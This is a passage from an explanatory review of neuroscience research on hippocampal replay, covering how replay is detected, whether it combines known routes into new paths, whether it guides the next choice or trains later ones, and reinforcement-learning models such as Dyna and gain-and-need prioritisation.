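The result depends on what researchers scramble. They can swap the cells' preferred places, slide each cell's firing map along the track, or randomly reorder the time slices of the decoded event. Reordering the slices was the weakest of the tests that Takigawa and colleagues compared. Place cells fire in bursts, so neighbouring slices often contain spikes from the same cell and decode to nearby places even when the activity means nothing. Reordering destroys that smoothness, so the original event stands out by comparison.

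Takigawa and colleagues estimated how often such mistakes happen by randomly reassigning the cells' identities in their data, so that every sequence their detector found was false. With a nominal error rate of 5% and two kinds of shuffle, the detector accepted 7.5% of the events from pauses on the tracks and 8.7% of those from the rest period afterwards. The rank-order score had an error rate of about 5% when it used one spike per cell and about 17% when it used every spike.

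The number of shuffles also matters. Tests using one shuffle accepted about 50% of candidate events as replay, and tests using two accepted about 40%. When the researchers tightened both methods to a 5% error rate, one shuffle accepted 32% and two accepted 35%. Two laboratories could therefore report quite different amounts of replay from the same recording. *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay* (2017), which examined replay shared between place cells and another kind of spatial neuron, found that adding a shuffle across time to one across space removed the most spurious results. Shuffling across time seems useful as a second test but weak as the only one.

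Takigawa and colleagues also checked the sequences they detected independently. They added up the decoded probability for each of the two tracks, ignoring order, and tested whether the total favoured the track whose sequence they had detected. This check works only for places the animal has visited often enough for the researchers to know well which cells fire there, so it can't be used for a path the animal had never run at the time of the replay event.

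Matches to rare paths are the most likely to be false. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 replay events with four familiar routes and one shortcut the animal has never run, at a 5% error rate for each. About 50 events would match the shortcut by chance, so a few dozen striking examples would prove little. The researcher has to show that the shortcut appears more often than it does in shuffled data.

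### A join between two known routes

Anoopum Gupta, David Redish and colleagues published the best-known example in 2010. *Hippocampal Replay Isn't Just Rehearsal*, an account from IGERT, the US training programme that funded Gupta, describes the experiment. Rats ran laps of a figure-eight maze, going up a central stem, turning left or right at the top, and returning down that side past feeding stations. Depending on the session, the rat had to always turn left, always turn right, or alternate. Each rat ran two sessions of different types a day.

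A rat that had run only left laps in the first session and was now running right laps was more likely to replay the left side when it paused to eat, even while sitting on the right. Some replays also ran from the top left corner straight across to the top right corner, a path no rat had taken because every lap approached the top from the stem.

The first finding is weaker evidence for simulation than the second, because the left side was a familiar route and replaying it just repeats an older experience. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) notes that animals and people often replay less recent routes more, and reproduces the pattern with a memory model that damps whatever was most active during learning. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found a related effect over a much shorter time.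 Just after a rat stopped, its replays tended to avoid the path it had come along.

Each crossing joined part of one known route, played backwards, to part of the other, played forwards, or the reverse, so only the combination was new. Pfeiffer describes a mechanism that could produce this without planning. When a rat runs from A to E, cells with neighbouring preferred places fire close together in time, and in one part of the hippocampus this seems to strengthen their connections in both directions. Activity that starts at E can then run back to A, although the rat never ran that way. In the figure-eight maze, the left and right routes meet at the top of the stem. Activity that starts at the left corner can run back to the meeting point, and from there it can continue down the stem or on to the right corner.

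The crossing is still not trivial under this explanation, because the brain must have stored which places adjoin which and be able to combine those links in a new order. Those links are much of what a transition function contains.

### An arm the rats could see but not enter

The next experiment used places the rats had never visited. Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, recorded 212 place cells in four rats on a T-shaped track. A grille of wooden bars blocked the stem just before the junction, so the rats could see both arms but not enter them. After 20 laps of the stem, an experimenter put food at the end of one arm and stood beside it to draw the rat's attention. The rat then rested for at least an hour before the experimenters removed the grille.

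Decoding requires knowing where each cell fires, which was impossible for arms the rats had not yet entered. So the researchers waited until the rats had run the arms, noted the order in which cells fired there, and searched the earlier rest periods for the same order. For comparison, they shuffled the cells' identities but kept each cell's spikes together.

| Rest period and path | Events | Matches | Share | Expected by chance |
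|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the cue, arm with food | 1,628 | 120 | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| After the cue, other arm | 1,657 | 73 | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Before the rats had seen the track, arm later baited | 1,307 | 62 | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Before the rats had seen the track, stem | 1,773 | 73 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The effect appeared only for the arm with food, and only after the rats had seen the food. All four rats showed it, and all four turned towards that arm first once they could. A second analysis, which decoded positions from all the spikes in three of the rats, gave nearly the same shares as the first, with 7.6% for the arm with food and 4.8% for the other.

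The effect is small, though. About 79 of the 1,628 events should have matched by chance, so the excess is around 41 events, or 2.5% of those tested. Roughly two-thirds of the matches are probably accidental, and nobody can be confident that any particular event depicts the unvisited arm.

The preference for the arm with food could also be an artefact of firing rates. While the food was on display, cells that would later fire on that arm were 1.8 times as active as cells for the other arm, and some of this difference persisted into the rest period. Decoding responds to how much cells fire as well as to their order, as *Experience-driven rate modulation is reinstated during hippocampal replay* (2022) points out. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues dealt with this reasonably well. Their main score counted only each cell's first spike, and the preference remained after they removed events to even out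 the activity.

### Sequences that exist before the experience

A deeper objection is that the sequence may not have represented the arm at all when it occurred. The hippocampus might hold a stock of ready-made firing sequences and assign one to each new place the animal explores. A researcher would then find the "future" sequence in sleep from before the animal knew anything about the place. George Dragoi and Susumu Tonegawa reported this pattern in mice and named it preplay. In *Distinct preplay of multiple novel spatial experiences in the rat* (2013), they estimated that, in a given setting, the recorded network of a rat's hippocampus could preplay at least 15 different future experiences.

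If preplay is common, finding a never-run path in a resting rat's hippocampal activity is weak evidence of simulation. The rats in the T-maze might have seen the food, become interested in that arm, and attached an existing sequence to it. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from active simulation of the route.

The best reply comes from the researchers' own control. If sequences existed in advance for any new place, there should have been preplay of the stem while the rats rested before first seeing the track, but they found none that was significant. Other groups have also failed to find preplay of completely new environments. However, one test of the stem came very close to significance (p = 0.053), so there may have been a weak effect.

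Grosmark and Buzsaki (2016) suggest why laboratories might disagree about preplay. They recorded 491 place cells in four rats during sleep before and after the rats explored a new track. Fast-firing cells changed little from one sleep to the next and carried only rough information about place. Slow-firing cells became much more precise during the exploration and fired together more in the sleep that followed. A sequence can therefore combine a fixed part that exists before the experience with a part that is learned, and the amount of apparent preplay would depend on which cells an experimenter records. On this view, replay is more than preplay, because the cells that specify place in detail change with experience.

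### Barriers that move

Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, avoided the problem of unfamiliar places by changing which paths were open within a very familiar one. Rats searched for chocolate milk in a square arena 90 centimetres across. The milk was in the same "home" well on every second trial and in one of eight other wells on the rest. Before each session, the experimenters chose a new home well and placed six transparent barriers in a new combination of six of the 12 slots, which allows 924 layouts. Some rats had more than 90 sessions.

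Three of the four rats had enough recorded cells for the replay analysis. The researchers recorded up to 295 place cells at once. Each session contained about 2,650 candidate events, of which roughly 150 (5.7%) met the standard for replay.

The replayed paths bent around the barriers. To measure this, Widloski and Foster cut every replay into short movements and scored each movement high if it ran parallel to a nearby barrier and low if it headed straight at one. They then scored the same replays against the 923 layouts that were not in place. In 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, the real layout scored higher than 95% of the others. Chance would produce one or two such sessions.

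Replays could in principle appear to avoid barriers because of a decoding artefact. Rats can't stand inside a barrier, so the researchers have less data from nearby spots, and a detector might reject replays that cross the barrier. Widloski and Foster therefore analysed all the candidate events instead of only the selected replays. For each pair of places, they measured the typical delay between activity for the first and activity for the second. The delay was longer when a barrier stood between the two places, so the effect does not depend on how the detector selects events.

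Most place cells kept their preferred spots from one layout to the next, but the order in which the hippocampus replayed those spots changed. This fits the idea of a transition function separate from the list of states. It is also the neural counterpart of Tolman's detour test, in which rats had to give up every route that passed through a blocked stretch.

Still, the rats had been walking around that day's barriers while the researchers recorded the replays. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* (2024) points out that the bending may simply reflect recent experience. Two observations count against the simplest version of this explanation: the replays matched the path a rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, and those that began at other wells ended at the home well more often than elsewhere. But a rat may well have run the same path to the home well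 earlier in the session. A better test would be to let rats see a new layout through a window, without walking it, and check whether the very first replays go around its barriers.

A few replays did pass through barriers. Widloski and Foster reproduced such replays in a simulated network by mixing in connections from earlier layouts, in which the gap had been open. If leftover connections are also the cause in animals, the replays that look most like invented paths repeat outdated experience.

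### Wandering through the map during sleep

Replay can produce new paths that are not directed at a goal. In 2019 Federico Stella, Jozsef Csicsvari and colleagues reported that after rats had foraged freely in a familiar open box, the paths represented in their sleep resembled Brownian motion, the random drifting of particles in a fluid. In Brownian motion, the average distance from the start grows with the square root of time. If a represented path covers 20 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, it will be only about 40 centimetres from its start on average after 40 milliseconds, whereas steady travel would take it 80. The rats' own foraging did not follow this pattern, so the sleeping hippocampus was not repeating their runs.

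These random-walk paths are new but stay on the animal's map of the box, so they fully count as recombinations. They are poor candidates for plans because a random walk has no destination. In contrast, the replays that Widloski and Foster recorded in awake rats ended at the home well more often than at other wells. The two results are compatible if the same network produces random paths during sleep and goals influence its replays when the rat is awake.

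Fairly simple mechanisms can produce replay of new paths and detours. In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023), replay moves between experiences according to their strength and similarity, and avoids returning to ones it has just visited. However, *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* (2023) observes that networks wired by straight-line distance strongly connect cells that represent places on opposite sides of a thin wall. Replay in these networks would tend to run through barriers, so the connections have to depend on which places an animal can travel between.

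### Replay in flying bats, and replay without ripples

Nearly all of this evidence comes from rodents, mostly on tracks that experimenters designed. In *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats*, Forli, Fan and colleagues (2025) recorded six Egyptian fruit bats over 23 sessions as they flew and rested freely, with 49 to 322 neurons active per session. They identified 2,887 replays among 16,468 candidates from the order in which neurons fired, and 3,775 replays by decoding the bats' position from neural activity. Replay ran both forward and backward under both methods, but forward replay was more common.

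A median of 69% of replays occurred when the bat was somewhere other than the start of the replayed flight. Replay did not simply follow the most frequent, most recent or most rewarded flights. The bats' long flights were nearly twice the length of their short ones (11.0 metres against 5.9), but replays of the two lasted about equally long, so the hippocampus replayed the long flights at a higher speed.

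However, the results from these bats cannot show whether replay includes never-taken paths, because the researchers matched every event to one of the few flight paths that the bat had flown that day. Much of the older work in rodents has the same limitation, because it compared events only with the track the rat had run. Such studies may make replay look more repetitive than it is.

Selecting events by their ripples introduces another bias. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, reanalyzed the recordings from the arena with barriers, looking for smoothly moving decoded positions without requiring a ripple or a burst of firing. They found 6,580 replays in 37 sessions from three rats, about 20% of which had neither a ripple nor a burst. These lasted about 270 milliseconds on average, too long for theta sequences, and occurred while the rats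 were almost motionless. In most sessions, they were more common in the real data than in data with the cells' identities shuffled.

Ripples also tended to occur when a replay passed through particular parts of the arena, wherever the rat itself was. Keeping only events with ripples therefore oversamples paths through those parts and misses others. Dropping the ripple requirement isn't safe everywhere, though. Takigawa and colleagues found that awake events with weak ripples still indicated one track over the other, but events with weak ripples from the rest afterwards hardly did. The ripple-free replays all came from awake rats, so the two studies agree where they overlap.

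### How much is new?

No experiment has measured what share of replay is recombination, and the share depends on the unit counted. If the unit is a step between neighbouring places, almost all the replay in these recordings is repetition. The shortcut across the figure-eight maze, the detours around barriers and the random walks in sleep all consist of steps over ground the animal had covered, though sometimes in the opposite direction.

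Recombination into new whole paths is common wherever animals have room to move freely, as in Stella's open box. It looks rare on tracks, where few new paths are possible and researchers seldom search for them. In *The hippocampus as a generative model*, Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026) argue that replay generates new samples from a learned model instead of only retrieving stored events. This seems right for familiar ground, and it makes a replay event much like a rollout, though often without a goal.

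Apart from the disputed cases of preplay, the evidence that replay includes paths over ground the animal has never touched comes from only four rats and about 40 more events than expected by chance.

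## Does replay guide the next choice or train the animal for later ones?

If replay can join familiar stretches of ground into new paths, it could help an animal in two ways. A rat that has paused to eat might replay a route to food and then take it. Or the replay might change what the rat has stored, so that it chooses better an hour or a day later. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences*, call the first idea the planning hypothesis. They contrast it with the idea that replay maintains and links memories of places for later use, without necessarily affecting the next move. Pfeiffer allows that replay may merely reflect connections the hippocampal cells already had.

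In the T-maze from the start of the report, after the feeding at the right end, the right turn is better according to the rat's model, but its stored value is still lower than the left turn's. If replay guides choices, a single replay of the right arm should be enough to send the rat right. If replay trains stored values, each replay changes them as much as one real run would, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the rat still goes left after two replays and turns right only after the third.

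The usual test for planning is whether a rat's replay predicts its next choice, but the results are hard to interpret. Replay that trains stored values would not predict the next choice on most trials, even though it eventually changes the rat's behaviour. When two options have nearly equal stored values, however, a single training replay can change the next choice and look exactly like planning.

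### Replay before a run to a known goal

The best-known evidence for planning comes from *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013). Four rats looked for liquid chocolate in an arena 2 metres square with 36 wells. On each trial, a rat first had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well, and could then get more at a "home" well. The home well stayed the same all day and changed the next day. In the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable well never repeated, so each of those runs home was a new pairing of start and goal.

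The researchers recorded up to 250 neurons at once and found 2,028 replays, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. When a rat was away from the home well, its replays ended there more often than anywhere else. They also matched the path the rat was about to take much more closely than the path it had just taken. Both results held in the first 19 trials.

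The rats did not tend to face the home well or their coming path during these replays, so the hippocampus wasn't just representing whatever lay in front of them. When a rat went somewhere other than home, the replay beforehand matched the path to that place and represented the home well less. Replay should not have changed with the rat's destination if it only marked the day's most rewarding place.

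Still, a match between replay and the next path does not show that the replay produced the choice. The rat may already have decided where to go, and the replay may reflect that intention. Pfeiffer and Foster suggest that a replay might strengthen links between the places on a route and their value, which the rat could then use as it passes through each place. Replay would then be training the rat, though only seconds before the run.

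Later work has found similar signals. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (August 2026) reports that, in the three seconds before an animal set off, firing sequences in CA1, the hippocampal region where most replay is recorded, differed according to its destination. In *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences* (2015), Takahashi had rats switch between three subtasks in one maze. Replay represented the subtask as well as the path, and only replays at the decision point reliably predicted which type of trial would be rewarded. Takahashi interprets this as retrieving a memory of an event. Such retrieval could help a rat choose without simulating a path it had never taken.

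### Replay of the place an animal avoids

In 2017 Wu, Ji and colleagues reported what looks like planning to avoid harm. Their rats ran on a track with a dark end and a light end, and preferred the dark end until they were shocked there. Later, when the rats approached the shock zone, the hippocampus replayed the path into it just before they turned back. A natural interpretation is that the rats foresaw the shock and changed their minds. Pfeiffer more carefully suggests that such replay informs behaviour without dictating it, since the rats turned back from the path they had replayed.

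The replay model of Diekmann and colleagues, in which replay favours strong and similar experiences, offers another explanation. The rats had run the whole track in three phases before any shock and had spent much of that time in the dark half. Their experiences there were therefore strong, and this alone made simulated replay enter the shock zone. The replay then helped the simulated learner avoid the zone. On this account, replay draws its content from memory and affects behaviour by training the animal.

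The avoidance result also makes the planning hypothesis hard to test. If replaying a path can lead a rat either to take it or to avoid it, almost any replay could count as a plan. The hypothesis is testable only if it predicts that replaying a place raises or lowers the odds that the rat goes there on that trial.

In 2019 Carey and colleagues found that rats' replay consistently shifted away from the goal they preferred, the opposite of what we would expect if replay were planning a route to it. Four rats ran a T-maze with food in the left arm and water in the right, over 19 sessions. The experimenters restricted their food on some days and their water on others. The rats mostly chose whichever they lacked, but hungry rats replayed more paths to water, and thirsty rats more paths to food. The shift was already present during the rest before each day's first run, and running the maze did not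 reverse it.

The rats often switched between hunger and thirst from one session to the next, so the unwanted arm on one day had often been the favourite the day before. Replay might therefore have reflected the previous day's preference. If so, a strong preference on one day should have led to strongly biased replay the next, but it did not. Instead, the replay bias was larger on days when the rats' preference that day was stronger.

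The rats seem more likely to have replayed the unwanted arm to maintain a neglected memory than to deliberate about the choice. They may have been replaying the arm in order to reject it, but replay favoured that arm most when the choice was easiest, when they should have had the least need to deliberate. The data are uneven, since one rat contributed 1,999 of the 3,780 detected sequences and another only 95, but the shift in replay was in the same direction in all four rats.

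### Eight arms and a moving goal

Gillespie and colleagues designed their experiment to settle, trial by trial, whether replay guides the next choice. They argued that earlier tasks had rarely included enough alternatives. Studies that supported planning had mostly left out remote or unwanted options, while those that supported memory had often used mazes so simple that a rat might not need to plan.

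Their maze had eight arms, and only one paid a large reward at any time. Each trial went as follows:

1. The rat poked its nose into a home port for a little food.
2. One of two central ports lit up at random, and the rat had to keep its nose there for between 2 and 20 seconds.
3. The eight arms became available and the rat chose one.

The rewarded arm stayed the same until the rat had collected between 4 and 15 rewards there. The reward then moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search again. The random port and the unpredictable wait prevented the rat from repeating a fixed sequence of movements and gave it time to replay before choosing.

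The researchers trained four rats until they did this well, then decoded hippocampal activity during sharp-wave ripples in 2-millisecond steps. About 95% of ripples contained a continuous representation of place. In each rat, between 35% and 47% of ripples represented a part of the maze the rat was not in. Most replay occurred in the central area, before the rat chose an arm.

Rats were no more or less likely to visit a maze arm next after replaying it. This held whether or not the arm had recently given a reward, and however long ago the rat had last been there. The test could have detected a plan to avoid an arm as well as a plan to approach one. The rats mostly replayed arms that had reliably given rewards in the past, even after the rewards stopped, and arms they had not visited for some time.

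This is the best evidence against the planning hypothesis in its simple form, but the task may explain part of the difference from Pfeiffer and Foster's result. A rat in the eight-arm maze has to remember which arm last gave a reward, and every arm opens off the same central area, so it has no route to work out. A rat in the open arena has to get from an arbitrary well to the home well by a path it may never have run. Replay might matter only when the animal has to find a route. The rats in the eight-arm maze were also highly practised, and such animals may rely less on looking ahead.

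Other evidence supports the idea that replay prepares the animal well in advance. Gillespie and colleagues cite work by Igata and colleagues in which replay represented an efficient route long before the rats began to use it reliably. From trial to trial, what a rat replayed was not linked to where it went next. Gradual training would produce this pattern, but planning the next run or recording recent runs would not.

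### Where and when the link appears

Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023), in *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, trained four rats to choose among three arms, two of which brought a shock near the eyes. Nearly all of the replay occurred in the reward area, where the rats ate and then waited ten seconds behind a closed door. Very little occurred at the choice point, where we would expect it if rats used replay to deliberate. Place cells that had changed their preferred spots during learning took part in replay more than cells that had stayed the same, which suggests that replay helps to store the changed map.

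The location of replay is weaker evidence about its purpose than it seems. Ripples occur mostly when a rat is still, especially when eating, so a rat running through a fork will produce few there, whatever their purpose. A moving rat could instead look ahead using theta sequences, which sweep ahead of its position. It could also choose its arm in the reward area before setting off. Ormond and colleagues' result still counts against the idea that rats stop at a fork and replay their options, at least once they know which arm is safe.

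Tong, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, found that replay predicted the next choice, but only for a short time. Rats in a T-maze could get sugar water for 4 seconds on one side or 2 seconds on the other, and over five days they came to prefer the 4-second side. The researchers then raised the 2-second reward to 8 seconds. The rats had no clear preference for a while, then switched to the 8-second side. In six of the rats, the researchers compared replay between trials, while the rats drank at the start of the maze, with the choices before and after it.

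| Stage | Trials compared with next choice | Replay matched next choice | Replay matched previous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled preference for 4 seconds | 81 | 50.6% | 54.3% |
| Reward changed, rats not yet adjusting | 34 | 44.1% | 60.0% |
| No clear preference | 70 | 65.7% | 45.1% |
| New preference for 8 seconds | 64 | 53.1% | 50.0% |

Only the 65.7% figure differs reliably from the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.0057). It would barely remain significant after correction for all eight comparisons in the table, but it represents just 46 of 70 trials. The difference between this stage and the settled stage is not quite significant on its own (p ≈ 0.06).

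Even if the effect is real, it fits both accounts. A rat with no preference has the most reason to deliberate, so planning predicts the effect at that stage. But stored values are also closest together then, so one training replay could change the choice. The sleep data fit the training account somewhat better. During sleep after the sessions without a preference, replay shifted towards the side with the larger reward, and the rats' behaviour shifted the same way the next day. Replay did not shift while the rats rested awake in a separate box.

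### Interrupting the ripples

Recordings can show only that replay and choice go together, so several groups have stopped ripples and looked at what the animals could no longer do. Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, did this while rats learned a W-shaped track with three arms. Food was available at the end of each arm, but only if the rat visited them in the order centre, left, centre, right, and so on. The task has two components:

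- Inbound: from either outer arm, return to the centre.
- Outbound: from the centre, go to the outer arm not visited last time.

The inbound rule depends only on where the rat is. The outbound rule also requires it to remember where it was before.

Each time a computer detected a ripple, it triggered a single electrical pulse to the fibres that drive CA1. The pulse ended the ripple within 25 milliseconds of its start and suppressed firing for about 100 milliseconds. Six rats received this treatment over eight days. Four control rats received the same pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds after each ripple, which left the ripple intact, and another four had no implant.

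Each of the six treated rats learned the outbound rule more slowly than any of the eight others, but they learned the inbound rule at a normal rate. Their place cells kept their preferred locations, and the cells' joint activity during later rest was normal, so the treatment had not damaged the map or the replay that follows experience. Three control rats also got worse when the experimenters switched them to the real treatment on days 9 and 10, which suggests that the ripples matter for using the outbound rule as well as for learning it.

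Jadhav and colleagues proposed that replay gives the prefrontal cortex information about past places and possible future ones. Their experiment can't separate these two roles. To apply the outbound rule, a rat needs to know which outer arm it came from, and a replay of the path it has just run would supply that without simulating the next run. The result shows that awake ripples support a choice that relies on recent memory, but not that they carry a plan.

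Other experiments interrupted ripples when rats had no choice to make, so guidance of an immediate choice cannot explain their results. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) reports that rats did worse on a spatial task when experimenters suppressed ripples after training. *Disruption of Ripple-Associated Hippocampal Activity During Rest Impairs Spatial Learning* (2010) reports a similar impairment after disruption during rest.

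Bhattarai and Dragoi (2026), in *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, extended this to learning that builds on existing knowledge. Rats learned that each of six flavours, given at the start of a run, meant food at the end of a particular arm. Training took 30 days, spread over six to eight weeks. The experimenters then replaced three of the flavours, and later all six, with new ones.

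In the first session with new flavours, the rats performed at about chance level. After a period of sleep and rest, their choices for all the new flavours improved together. They learned the new flavours in about 1.1 sessions on average, compared with 16 for the original set. Changes in hippocampal activity during the sleep and rest predicted the improvement, and when the researchers disrupted ripples in that period, the fast learning did not occur.

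The rats had tried the new flavours only three times each, so they had little experience to repeat. Bhattarai and Dragoi argue that the sleeping hippocampus reorganised its activity to link the new flavours to a map the rats already had, and that repeating earlier sequences would not have been enough. The fast learning does look like use of an internal model. Performance fell to chance when the researchers hid the wall landmarks behind curtains, so the rats were relying on a map of the room. But the disruption shows only that the hippocampus does something necessary during ripples, which might be strengthening the few new memories the rats had.

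### Why stopping every ripple cannot identify a plan

Suppose a rat produces ten ripples before choosing a maze arm. Five represent the place where it is sitting, two the arm it last visited, two an arm it has neglected and one the arm it is about to enter. A pulse that stops all ten removes the candidate plan along with the nine other events, so if the rat then chooses badly, any of the ten might have been the one it needed. The delayed pulse that Jadhav and colleagues used as a control rules out the stimulation itself as the cause, but it does not show which content mattered.

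The loss may also be unrelated to what is replayed. Replay involves activity in many brain regions, so stopping ripples may disturb communication between the hippocampus and the cortex. Removing ripples throughout training also makes it hard to separate effects on the next choice from effects on learning, the same problem that arose when Miller and colleagues silenced the hippocampus during the two-step task.

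A better experiment would decode each replay event as it happened and interrupt only those that represented one particular arm. If replay guides the next choice, interrupting replay of the left arm should change how likely the rat is to go left on that trial. If it trains or maintains memory, the next choice should hardly change, but the rat should later know the left arm less well.

Speed is the main technical obstacle. Replays in Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings lasted about 104 milliseconds on average. If a pulse arrives 25 milliseconds after a replay starts, a decoder that uses 10-millisecond slices has only two complete slices, too few to identify a path. If the pulse comes later, part of the path is replayed first, and that part may be enough to have an effect.

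It is easier to tell which of two environments a replay event represents, and researchers have done this in sleeping rats. In a 2020 experiment by Gridchyn, Csicsvari and colleagues, rats learned where to find food in two environments. While the rats slept, the researchers decoded their hippocampal activity in real time and interrupted only the events that represented one of the environments. The rats later remembered the food locations in that environment less well, but their memory of the other was largely intact. This is good evidence that the content of replay during sleep matters for later memory. None of the awake studies on either side of the dispute interrupted replay selectively in this way just before a choice.

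Coulter, Frank and colleagues used a feedback method that rewards rats for representing a chosen place, which might offer another way to test this. Researchers could train rats to represent one arm more often and see whether their next choices change. If the rats visited that arm more, though, that could be because the reward for representing the arm made the arm itself more attractive.

### Preparing in advance

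Recent reviews have moved away from the idea that replay plans the next choice. *Awake replay* (2025), a review in *Trends in Neurosciences*, found only marginal support in the rodent evidence for a role in immediate decisions. It proposes instead that awake replay lets animals learn from events that are not happening at the time, for use in pursuing later goals, and tags memories so that sleep strengthens the important ones first. The next section describes a theory of which events the brain should replay first, which gives the learning role a precise form.

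Neuroscientists have long compared planning to search algorithms in artificial intelligence, which simulate future actions to choose the next one. In *Planning in the Brain: It's Not What You Think It Is*, Mattar and Daw (2026) argue that "planning" should cover a wider class of computations in which simulation supports learning, often well before the animal has to decide. On this view, a rat that replays a route while eating and uses it the next day has planned, even though it simulated nothing at the moment of choice.

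This definition explains why replay so often fails to predict the next choice even though animals without ripples learn badly. It also counts more kinds of replay as planning. Gillespie and colleagues' rats replayed arms that no longer gave reward, and replay that only preserves the memory of an arm does not evaluate an action. To support learning in Mattar and Daw's sense, simulation has to change what the animal would do, and few of the rodent experiments have measured whether a particular replay changed a stored value.

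The evidence also does not rule out that replay helps guide the choice being made, at least in people. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, looked for both functions in one task. Twenty-four volunteers moved through two "worlds" made of pictures. Each world had two paths, each a fixed sequence of three pictures that ended in a number of points that drifted over time. A trial could begin from either of two starting screens, which offered the same two paths under different symbols.

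A model-free learner that gets a good result from one starting screen has no reason to favour the matching symbol on the other. The volunteers favoured it as strongly as if they had started from the same screen, so they were using their knowledge of the paths. Planning therefore helps most when the starting screen has changed since the last visit to that world.

The researchers recorded magnetic signals from the volunteers' brains and looked for signs of the pictures reappearing in order, about 70 milliseconds apart. Before a choice, replay of the current world's paths was stronger when the starting screen had changed, but replay of the other world's paths was not. After the volunteers had seen their points and had nothing left to decide on that trial, replay was stronger for paths they had visited less often recently.

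The second finding closely resembles what Gillespie and colleagues saw in rats. The first is better evidence for planning, but the researchers summed the replay of both available paths. It therefore shows that people replayed more when planning was useful, but not that replay determined which path they took. People also took slightly longer to choose when the screen had changed, so the extra replay might accompany extra effort without contributing to the choice.

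Rats do not show this clean division in time, either. In the eight-arm maze, replay of neglected places occurred mostly before the choice, during pauses that Gillespie and colleagues had built into the task for planning.

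## Which learning algorithm best explains what is replayed?

If replay mostly prepares an animal for later choices, something must determine which experiences it replays. A rat has far more experience than it could ever replay, and some of it is much more useful than the rest. Several theories make precise predictions about which experiences an animal will replay, and many of them build on Dyna, an algorithm that Richard Sutton published in 1990.

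### Dyna

Dyna learns from real and simulated experience with the same update:

1. The learner takes an action and finds a reward and a new state.
2. It corrects the stored value of that action using the Q-learning update.
3. It records in its model which state and reward followed the action.
4. It picks an action it has taken before, looks up what followed, and applies the Q-learning update again as if it had just taken that action. It repeats this step a fixed number of times.
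5. It chooses its next action by comparing stored values, then returns to step 1.

Without steps 3 and 4, this would be ordinary Q-learning. The rat in the T-maze shows what they add. After the feedings at the right end, which now has a stored value of 4, its values at the junction are still 0 for turning right and 0.9 for turning left. While the rat rests, it simulates one right turn, with a learning rate of 0.5:

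> Q(right) ← 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 4 − 0) = 1.8

On its next run the rat turns right, although it has never run there for food. More simulated turns would raise the value to 2.7, then 3.15, and eventually to 3.6, the value a one-step look-ahead would have given at the junction.

Dyna therefore requires that replay change stored values, and there is some evidence that it can. *Hippocampal replays under the scrutiny of reinforcement learning models* (Cazé, Khamassi and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated a reward pathway in sleeping mice every time a chosen place cell fired. After waking, the mice were four to five times as likely to stay in that cell's preferred place. The reward was artificial, so the result shows that the sleeping brain can attach value to a reactivated place, but not that it normally does.

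The same review reports that rats with more ripples at the reward site hesitated less at the choice point, and that interrupting ripples made rats hesitate more. We would expect this if replay does in advance some of the computation that a rat would otherwise do at the choice point.

Step 4 doesn't specify which action to pick. Sutton's original version picks at random, which is wasteful. In a maze with 100 possible moves, a random pick finds the one that matters once in 100 tries, and even then picking it achieves nothing if the place it leads to has an outdated value.

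Computer scientists improved on this in the 1990s with prioritized sweeping. When the learner finds something surprising in a state, it first updates the actions that lead to that state, then the actions that lead to the states before it. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* explains that good and bad surprises count equally in this method, because both mean the stored values need correcting.

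### Gain and need

In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw asked which replay would be most useful to an animal at a given moment. They defined a replay's usefulness as the extra future reward the animal can expect because of it, and showed that this is the product of two terms, gain and need. *Exploring replay* describes their theory as a synthesis of Dyna and prioritized sweeping.

Gain is the improvement in the animal's choice at the replayed state:

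> Gain(s, a) = Σ π_new(b) Q_new(s, b) − Σ π_old(b) Q_new(s, b)

Here π(b) is the probability of choosing action b in state s, before or after the replay, and each sum covers all the actions available in s. Both sums use the updated values, so a replay that leaves the choice probabilities unchanged has no gain, however wrong the old value was.

Need is the number of times the animal can expect to visit a state, with later visits counting for less. The successor representation stores this quantity.

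Suppose the rat in the T-maze always takes the option with the highest stored value. Replaying the right turn raises its value from 0 to 1.8 and switches the rat's choice from the left turn, which is worth 0.9, so the gain is 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. Replaying the left turn changes nothing, so its gain is 0. If the rat is one step from the junction, its need for the junction is 0.9, counting only the next visit, and the priority of replaying the right turn is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it is ten steps away, its need falls to 0.35 and the priority to 0.31.

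These two terms produce replay in both directions. In a simple example, places A, B and C lie in a row, with food just beyond C, and the learning rate is 1 and the discount factor 0.9. When the rat first finds the food, the value of running on from C rises to 1. Replaying the step from B to C raises the value of running on from B to 0.9, which gives the rat a reason to run on where it previously had no preference. Replaying the step from A to B becomes useful only after that, and gives a value of 0.81. If the rat had replayed that step first, it would have copied a value of 0 from B. The most useful replay therefore moves backwards from the food, one place at a time.

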